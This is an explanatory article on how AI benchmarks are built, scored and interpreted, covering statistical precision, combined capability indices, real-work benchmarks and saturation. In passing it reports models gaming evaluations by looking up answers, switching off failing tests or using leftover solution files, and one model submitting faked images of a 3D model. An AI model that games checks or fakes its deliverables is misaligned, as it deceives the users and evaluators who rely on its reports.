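# Benchmarks as measures of AI progress: saturation, gaming and process-based evaluation

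## What is a benchmark, and what does its score measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Many consist of a few hundred to a few thousand questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that served as a reference point for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Developers quote benchmark scores when they release and market a model. Benchmarks also help regulators decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

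AI research came to be organised around shared tests because money was short. By the mid-1980s American funders had grown wary of the field, which often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation as a solution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would prepare common speech datasets, and Wayne would grade the programme by results on them. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes one product of that programme, the TIMIT collection of 1988, which held 6,300 utterances from 630 speakers and already had separate parts for training and testing. Researchers had objected to two tests a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour. Computer vision later adopted the same format. From 2010 the yearly ImageNet challenge gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs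 in 1,000 categories and scored every team's system on the same unseen images. A system made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won and turned much of the field towards deep learning. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who defends the rankings that benchmarks produce but criticises much else about them, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

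The ImageNet teams trained on the same data, but each developer of a large language model now assembles its own training data, so developers share only the test.

### The parts of a benchmark

An *item* is one question or task. The *grader* is whatever marks the response, and it largely determines what kinds of item a benchmark can contain.

The simplest grader is an answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, written by subject experts in dozens of academic subjects. Each question has a known answer that is easy to check, but this format excludes questions that can be answered well in different ways.

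Two programs can look nothing alike and do the same thing, so HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, grades code by running software tests on it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The model receives a description of a function and writes the code, which the grader runs on an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A problem counts as solved if the code passes every test. The researchers also tried a standard measure of textual similarity to a reference solution, which often gave wrong programs higher marks than right ones.

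Essays can't be graded by matching an answer key or running a test, so another language model usually grades them. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses GPT-5.1 as its judge. The judge receives the key points of the official answer as a rubric, and the essay's mark is the fraction of those points it covers. Model judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from models of their own family. A good rubric seems to matter more than a capable judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that judges with a rubric gave nearly the same grades regardless of their reasoning effort, while judges with neither a rubric nor an official answer became unreliable and more generous.

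The fourth kind of grader is a crowd. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site turns the votes into a ranking. It has no fixed items, so it is a benchmark only in a loose sense, and its scores only compare models with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most people voted, so the crowd's judgment of which answer was better stayed steady even as its standard for a good enough answer changed.

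A *metric* combines the marks into one number, often accuracy, which is the share of items correct. Even a plain average involves choices. *JFinBench* averages the marks within each of six exams and then gives the exams equal weight, so an item in a short exam counts for more than an item in a long one.

A benchmark score applies to a model in a particular *test setup*, which is everything around the model during the test, including the wording of the prompt, the tools, the limits on time or text, and the surrounding software. More reasoning effort generally raises scores, and the same model can have materially different capabilities when hosted by different companies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators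 record the whole setup.

Many benchmarks also report a *human baseline*, the score that people reach on the same items. It helps readers interpret a model's score, provided they know who took the test and how. On *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions, Rein, Bowman and colleagues (2023) found that people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. A model that scored 50% would be above the baseline for people from other fields but below the one for specialists.

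The conditions under which people are tested can matter as much to a human baseline as their expertise. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. People then answered 960 such questions under four viewing conditions. Those who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second. The other seven of those 13 could therefore be called "superhuman" or not depending on the viewing conditions, which benchmark reports almost never mention.

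### One attempt or several

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Pass@1* is the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt, often averaged over repeated runs. *Pass@k* is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts.

To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues generated *n* attempts at each problem (200 in their case), counted the number *c* that passed the tests, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

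$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* all fail. If 20 of 200 attempts at a problem pass, the problem's pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is about 66%.

The gap between the two metrics can be very large. OpenAI's Codex, the model for which Chen, Tworek and colleagues built HumanEval, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. But pass@100 assumes there is a way to pick out a correct program among the hundred. Here that was the test suite itself, which a programmer who wants a single suggestion doesn't have. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With a hundred attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose a program, and 44.5% when they used the model's own probabilities.

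For unsupervised work, the chance that *every* attempt succeeds may be more informative than the chance that at least one does. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, while the chance of all three succeeding is 0.7³, or about 34%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) similarly argues that pass@k tends to reward lucky successes over reliability.

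### How precise is a score?

A benchmark contains some of the questions that its makers could have asked. A different selection would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the calculation for language models. If a model answers a fraction *s* of *n* independent items correctly, with each item marked right or wrong, then

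$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. A score of 90% on 30 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 0.055, or about 5.5 points.

Suppose a rival model scores 82% on the same 500 items, a lead of two points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, about 2.5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Miller recommends a more precise comparison, which takes the difference between the models item by item. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and this comparison cancels the shared part of the variation. If the two sets of marks have a correlation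 of 0.5, the standard error of the lead falls to about 1.8 points, but the 95% interval still includes zero, from roughly −1.4 to +5.4. Under the same assumptions, it would take around 1,500 items for the interval around a two-point lead to exclude zero.

On the 30-item test, a single run cannot produce a two-point lead, because each item is worth 3.3 points. The formula also starts to fail at that size, where its 95% interval for a score of 90% extends past 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives about 74% to 97% for the same score.

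Repeating the test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions are in the set. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, unlimited repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance. Treating similar items as independent can also make the standard error too small. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 items, but they are 250 problems in several languages each. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error for one real model nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

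### From the score to the ability

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses the term "generalisation inference" for predicting from a benchmark score how a model will do on more questions of the same kind. This inference requires enough items, drawn independently from one population, and test data that are independent of the model, which rules out training on them. People who quote benchmark scores usually want to draw a broader conclusion, for instance that a model is good at mathematics or can do a programmer's job. That conclusion requires further assumptions, which need their own evidence. The paper compares it with intelligence testing, where a score on a set of puzzles is used to infer a general ability that nobody can observe directly.

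*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A child who has just moved from Brazil may multiply perfectly well and still fail an arithmetic test made up of long word problems in English, because for this child the test measures reading. Adding more word problems would reduce the standard error but would not correct this. Validity also depends on what someone claims the score shows. HumanEval consists of short, self-contained functions, some comparable to simple interview questions, so a high score is decent evidence that a model can write such functions and much weaker evidence that it can maintain a large program. Phan and colleagues were careful to limit their claim, writing that a high score on their exam would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions.

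A test can suit its purpose and still mislead about a particular test-taker. *Performance* is what someone or something scores on a test, and *competence* is the underlying ability the test should reveal. A fluent French speaker with a fever may do badly in an oral exam, and a tourist who has memorised ten sentences may do well in a short one. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, participants' accuracy changed by 14 points between viewing conditions, although their ability to see stayed the same. Scores can also understate or overstate a model's ability. A poor prompt can hide an ability that the model has, so evaluators adjust prompts and settings before they conclude that it cannot do something. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will still get about a quarter of them right.

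Looking at more than the score is one way to check whether a high score reflects ability. *Outcome evaluation* scores only the final answer or the final state of a task. *Process-based evaluation* gathers evidence about how the answer or result was produced. A driving test is process-based because the examiner watches how the candidate uses the mirrors and signals and controls the car's speed, and can fail a candidate who reaches the destination without an accident. A test that checked only whether the car had arrived would be cheaper to run, but it would pass people who had run red lights.

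All four graders described above judge outcomes. The answer key checks the final choice, the software tests check what the code does, and the model judge and the voters see the finished answer. Evidence about process has to come from the reasoning trace (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer), the log of an agent's actions, or measurements of activity inside the model. In its guidance, the International Network tells evaluators to keep and read full logs, partly because models sometimes look up benchmark answers online, switch off a failing test or find a solution file left in the test environment. A grader that checks only the final result can mark an item as solved in any of these cases.

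## Do higher scores show that a model is more capable in general?

Even an honestly earned score covers only one set of tasks. The best argument that a model with higher scores is also better at intellectual work in general is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in quite different subjects. As a result, a single number for each model predicts most of its scores.

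Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, measured this pattern with rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) also found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest, which he attributed to a shared factor he called *g*, for general intelligence.

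### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to build a common scale. The paper, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assigns each model *m* a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

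This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. It is nearly flat at the bottom, where the benchmark is far too hard for the model, and at the top, where it is far too easy. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability lets the model solve most of them, so the curve is steep.

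With a slope of 1, the equation gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Odds of a correct answer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Capability rises by two units from each row to the next, but the score rises by 38 percentage points the first time and only 10 the second. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress had slowed.

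The slope can also mislead by making a gain in capability look larger than it is. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, that increase should raise the score from 83% to 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 4, the same increase would raise it from 12% to 90%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairings, but the method works with missing scores as long as the benchmarks overlap. An old model and a new one with no test in common can be compared through models released between them that took some of each one's tests. The researchers could infer only differences between capability and difficulty from the scores, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. They fixed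 both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale with no maximum where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it should track a broad ability useful for many tasks, but warns that a specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

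A small lead on the index is weak evidence that a model is more capable. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) describes a change that lets Epoch AI estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give the probability as 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities depend on the index's assumptions, including that a single number can adequately describe a model's capability. In *AI Cartography*, an analysis of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise.

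To test how well one number fits, Ho and colleagues compared the scores that the equation predicts with the scores that models actually got. The average R² (roughly, the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for) was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

A stricter check is whether the combined capability score predicts something it wasn't fitted to. The research group METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between the combined score and time horizon on about 60% of the models with a known time horizon, then tested it on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. Using one benchmark at a time, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks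 did better than the combined score, but on far fewer models. This is fairly good evidence that combining benchmarks measures something real better than picking one does.

The common scale also lets researchers follow progress for longer than a single benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration, but their detection method also reported one 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up by about 40% in 2024, which makes some acceleration more believable.

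### What one number leaves out

Some models score higher or lower on a benchmark than the equation predicts from their capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images.

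Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it measures how well a model does across all the benchmarks.

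The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models with high values did well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest values all belonged to Claude models and the five lowest to OpenAI models, which is why the paper's title uses the word "Claudiness".

The component analysis's figure of about half is well below the fitted curve's R² of 0.71 to 0.81, but both figures depend on which models are included. The component analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023, which leaves out many comparisons with much weaker models. Including those comparisons makes a single dimension appear to explain more of the variation, because very weak models do badly on everything. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the five most similar results, which may have made the data look more consistent than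 they are.

Even a minor second dimension can matter to someone choosing a model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. At the time, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. (Epoch AI refits the index as results arrive, so Astra's figure later changed.) But on software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a programmer who went by the overall score would have picked the model with the weaker software results.

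### Why might scores rise together?

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. In its notes on the rank correlations, Epoch AI points out that almost any benchmark will put models released years apart in the same order. METR's results, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and any reasonable test would put Opus 4.5 first. Two benchmarks can correlate highly over such a range and still rank the models that someone might choose between today very differently.

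Time can't explain why the same models improved at so many things. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on all of them.

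In the contingent world, benchmark scores are related in the way that a country's services are. Countries with good hospitals also tend to have good railways and universities, because a rich country can pay for all three. A statistician would find a strong common factor in the data, even though building a hospital doesn't improve the railways.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. If most developers draw on mostly the same public text, then a model that learns more from it will improve on every subject the text covers well. The correlation between scores on those subjects would be weak evidence of how well a model does on a subject that the text hardly covers.

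We would expect roughly the same benchmark scores in both worlds, so the correlations can't show which one is real. Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also some evidence for it, though such training may improve performance on other tasks too. But early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks, as we would expect in the deep world.

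The distinction matters most for tasks that nobody has measured. If the deep account is right, a model with a higher index score should also be better at those tasks. If the contingent account is right, the higher score still shows real improvement across what benchmarks cover, but predicts much less about anything else. Epoch AI suggests testing this directly by building a benchmark of something unusual that no model has trained on and seeing whether results on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them.

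Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. In its notes on the index, Epoch AI says this would make the index overestimate some models, and that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do it more aggressively. The gap in capability between those models and the leading closed ones may therefore be larger than the difference in their index scores.

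The tests may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the abilities in their names. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable results because of answer formatting. If the labels are accurate, two tests of reasoning should agree more than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge, but tests with the same label often didn't agree more than tests with different labels.

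The researchers repeated the comparison on individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether held-out answers were correct, once using a single ability per model and once using a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities improved the AUC by an average of 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. Since the gain was no larger for the mixed pairs, the comparison provided no evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities.

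A single general ability would produce this result, but the format of a test also matters. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues measured how well testing the same concept and using the same answer format each predicted agreement in the rankings. The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format. So some of the agreement between tests may come from models being good or bad at a kind of test, such as multiple choice or writing answers that a model judge rates highly.

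One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias that may partly measure reasoning. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable". A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. Better reasoning could therefore raise a model's BBQ score and be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

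Some differences between models don't fit on a scale from worse to better. In the same data, models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model refuses harmless ones. A reader can't infer from a rise in the general factor where a new model stands on that trade-off.

### What do the tests sample?

A common factor can only reflect the tasks that went into it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) made this objection before anyone was combining dozens of benchmarks into an index. Its title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has an odd collection of rooms, including a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

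Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "general" ability are too limited to measure it, because every dataset is finite and made in a particular context for particular purposes. Their main examples are ImageNet, a photograph-labelling test, and GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. Researchers treated progress on these as progress towards general visual recognition and general language understanding. To test a general ability, benchmark makers would need to choose tasks systematically, or from a theory of what the ability consists of. Raji and colleagues found that they had mostly assembled what was easily available. They think benchmarks work well for practical, narrowly defined tasks such as speech recognition, where one can ask whether the test resembles the real job.

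Part of this criticism is out of date. In 2021 a typical system was trained on examples from the benchmark it would be tested on, whereas one model now takes tests in dozens of subjects, and the index combines the results. That is much better evidence of breadth than a high score on GLUE was. Selection is still a problem, however, because adding tests doesn't help if people keep choosing them for convenience. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, without any change in the models. The index's measure of general ability therefore depends partly on which tests people happened to build.

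Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how carefully people build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was supposed to measure, how its makers chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they claimed based on the results.

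Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using items because they were easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

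These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a difference of a few points means little. The review also gives widely used and obscure benchmarks the same weight. Still, it supports the main point made by Raji and colleagues. The field had produced hundreds of tests, and the makers of nearly half of them had given no reason to believe that a high score showed the ability the test was named for.

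Another 38.2% of the benchmarks took items from human exams or other existing material. Exams for people rely on the fact that people can memorise only so much. A medical examiner can ask a hundred questions about a syllabus of many thousands of facts and treat a good mark as a sign of understanding, because hardly anyone could memorise the whole syllabus and every past paper without understanding some of it. A language model has read far more than any student, so the same mark is weaker evidence of understanding.

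Bean and colleagues give an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, because the competition is meant to test mathematical ideas and contestants have limited time. A model's score would therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggled with when the review appeared. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because a person who can answer one version can usually answer the others, but small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

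None of this rules out a general ability in models. But evidence that an exam score predicts something about people, such as competent work in the profession, doesn't show that it predicts the same thing about models. That would require separate evidence from models.

### Do the scores predict real work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from jobs that people had been paid to do. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, worth more than $144,000 in total. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

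An agent receives the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Human reviewers compare the result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects where reviewers judge the agent's work acceptable.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of its 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of the top score is about 3 points, so chance cannot explain the rise.

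Changes in the test setup can explain some of the rise from 2.5% to 16.1%. For the July results, the evaluators added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. (Export controls cut its test short after 218 projects. If it had failed all of the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still the highest at the time.) The scores therefore measure what models and the software around them could do together, and don't separate the two. That combination is the relevant thing to measure for someone who wants to know whether AI can do the work, but not for someone who wants to know how much the model itself improved.

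The index is also expensive to run, because model judges can't yet replace human graders. Evaluators calibrated an automatic judge on older models and tested it on newer ones. It ranked the newer models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the file and inspecting the shape.

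The Remote Labor Index supports the view that higher scores reflect general improvement. Its projects are very different from exam questions and cover many fields where an answer key would be impossible. Over 13 months in which scores on conventional benchmarks kept rising, agents went from almost never satisfying a client to doing so about two times in five. The model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 also had the highest automation rate in Anthropic's table.

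It gives less support to using a general score to predict how much work a model can do. According to 新智元, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in areas such as programming, but this pattern does not hold on these projects. That limits what we can conclude from the close fit between capability and METR's time horizons. In November, the best model still failed to deliver acceptable work on most of the projects.

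Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work also suggests that a model with a record score on the capabilities index may not be able to replace the person who does a job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that the organisation's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In October 2026 the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard for an employee. These are the tasks of one small organisation, however, and a model that does two-thirds of what a task requires may still save its user a lot of time.

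Hong and colleagues offer three reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, not by what a job requires. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools prepare pupils for the SAT.

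## How fast do benchmarks stop distinguishing between models?

When benchmark makers pick items that current models fail, newer models tend to solve them, and the best models' scores end up close together near the top of the scale. When GPQA came out in November 2023, its science questions were too hard for skilled people with free use of the web, and GPT-4 scored 38.8% on a subset called GPQA Diamond. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 82.9% to 87.7% for the five best models two years later. In September 2026, less than three years after GPQA's release, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its intelligence index because models had saturated it.

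### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but well below the apparent maximum, the benchmark has *stagnated*.

A stagnated benchmark can become useful again, because a new kind of model may score well above the others. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example in their conference slides. A saturated benchmark, by contrast, has no room left for a better model to score higher.

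Neither definition refers to human performance. Many benchmarks have no reliable human baseline, and models that have all passed the human score can still differ widely.

### Measuring how crowded the top is

The researchers turned their definition into an index between 0 and 1, which they calculate from public leaderboards. It compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best model's score, $s_5$, on a benchmark of $n$ items. The standard error of the gap between them is

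$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

With α = 1, this is the ordinary standard error for the difference between two independent scores. A smaller α increases the error, as if the test had fewer items. Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5, which counts 1,000 items as about 32. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Under the ordinary formula, the largest would have such small errors that they would almost never count as saturated.

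The next step expresses the gap in standard errors, and the last step converts it into the index:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. The paper labels values between 0.01 and 0.3 as "low" saturation, values from 0.7 as "high" and values from 0.9 as "very high".

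Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 90%. With α = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.1636 / 31.6) = 0.072, or 7.2 points. The two-point gap is 0.28 standard errors and the index is 0.93, which is very high. With α = 1, the standard error is 1.3 points, the gap is 1.56 standard errors and the index is 0.09, which is low.

The paper's sensitivity check shows the same problem on real benchmarks. When the researchers changed α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% with the same label. Akhtar and colleagues say that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label, but some moved much further. The table below gives the index for five benchmarks the paper discusses, along with the value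 the same figures produce when α is 1.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with α = 0.5 | Index with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
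| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

LiveCodeBench goes from high saturation to very low. The gap between its first and fifth models is 2.9 ordinary standard errors, so the first is better by a conventional test. It may be reasonable to require a wider gap, since leaderboards often combine results from different test setups and the ordinary formula ignores this source of error. But there is no theoretical reason for the allowance to be the square root of the number of items. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by how close their top scores are than for deciding whether a particular one has saturated.

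### How common is saturation?

With α = 0.5, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The researchers drew most of the benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and generally required a benchmark to appear in at least five reports. The figure of about half therefore describes widely used tests. It would be lower with a larger α.

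The 29 also include benchmarks that have only stagnated. The formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot show whether higher scores are possible. LiveBench, for example, has the highest index in the table, although its best models score only about 79%.

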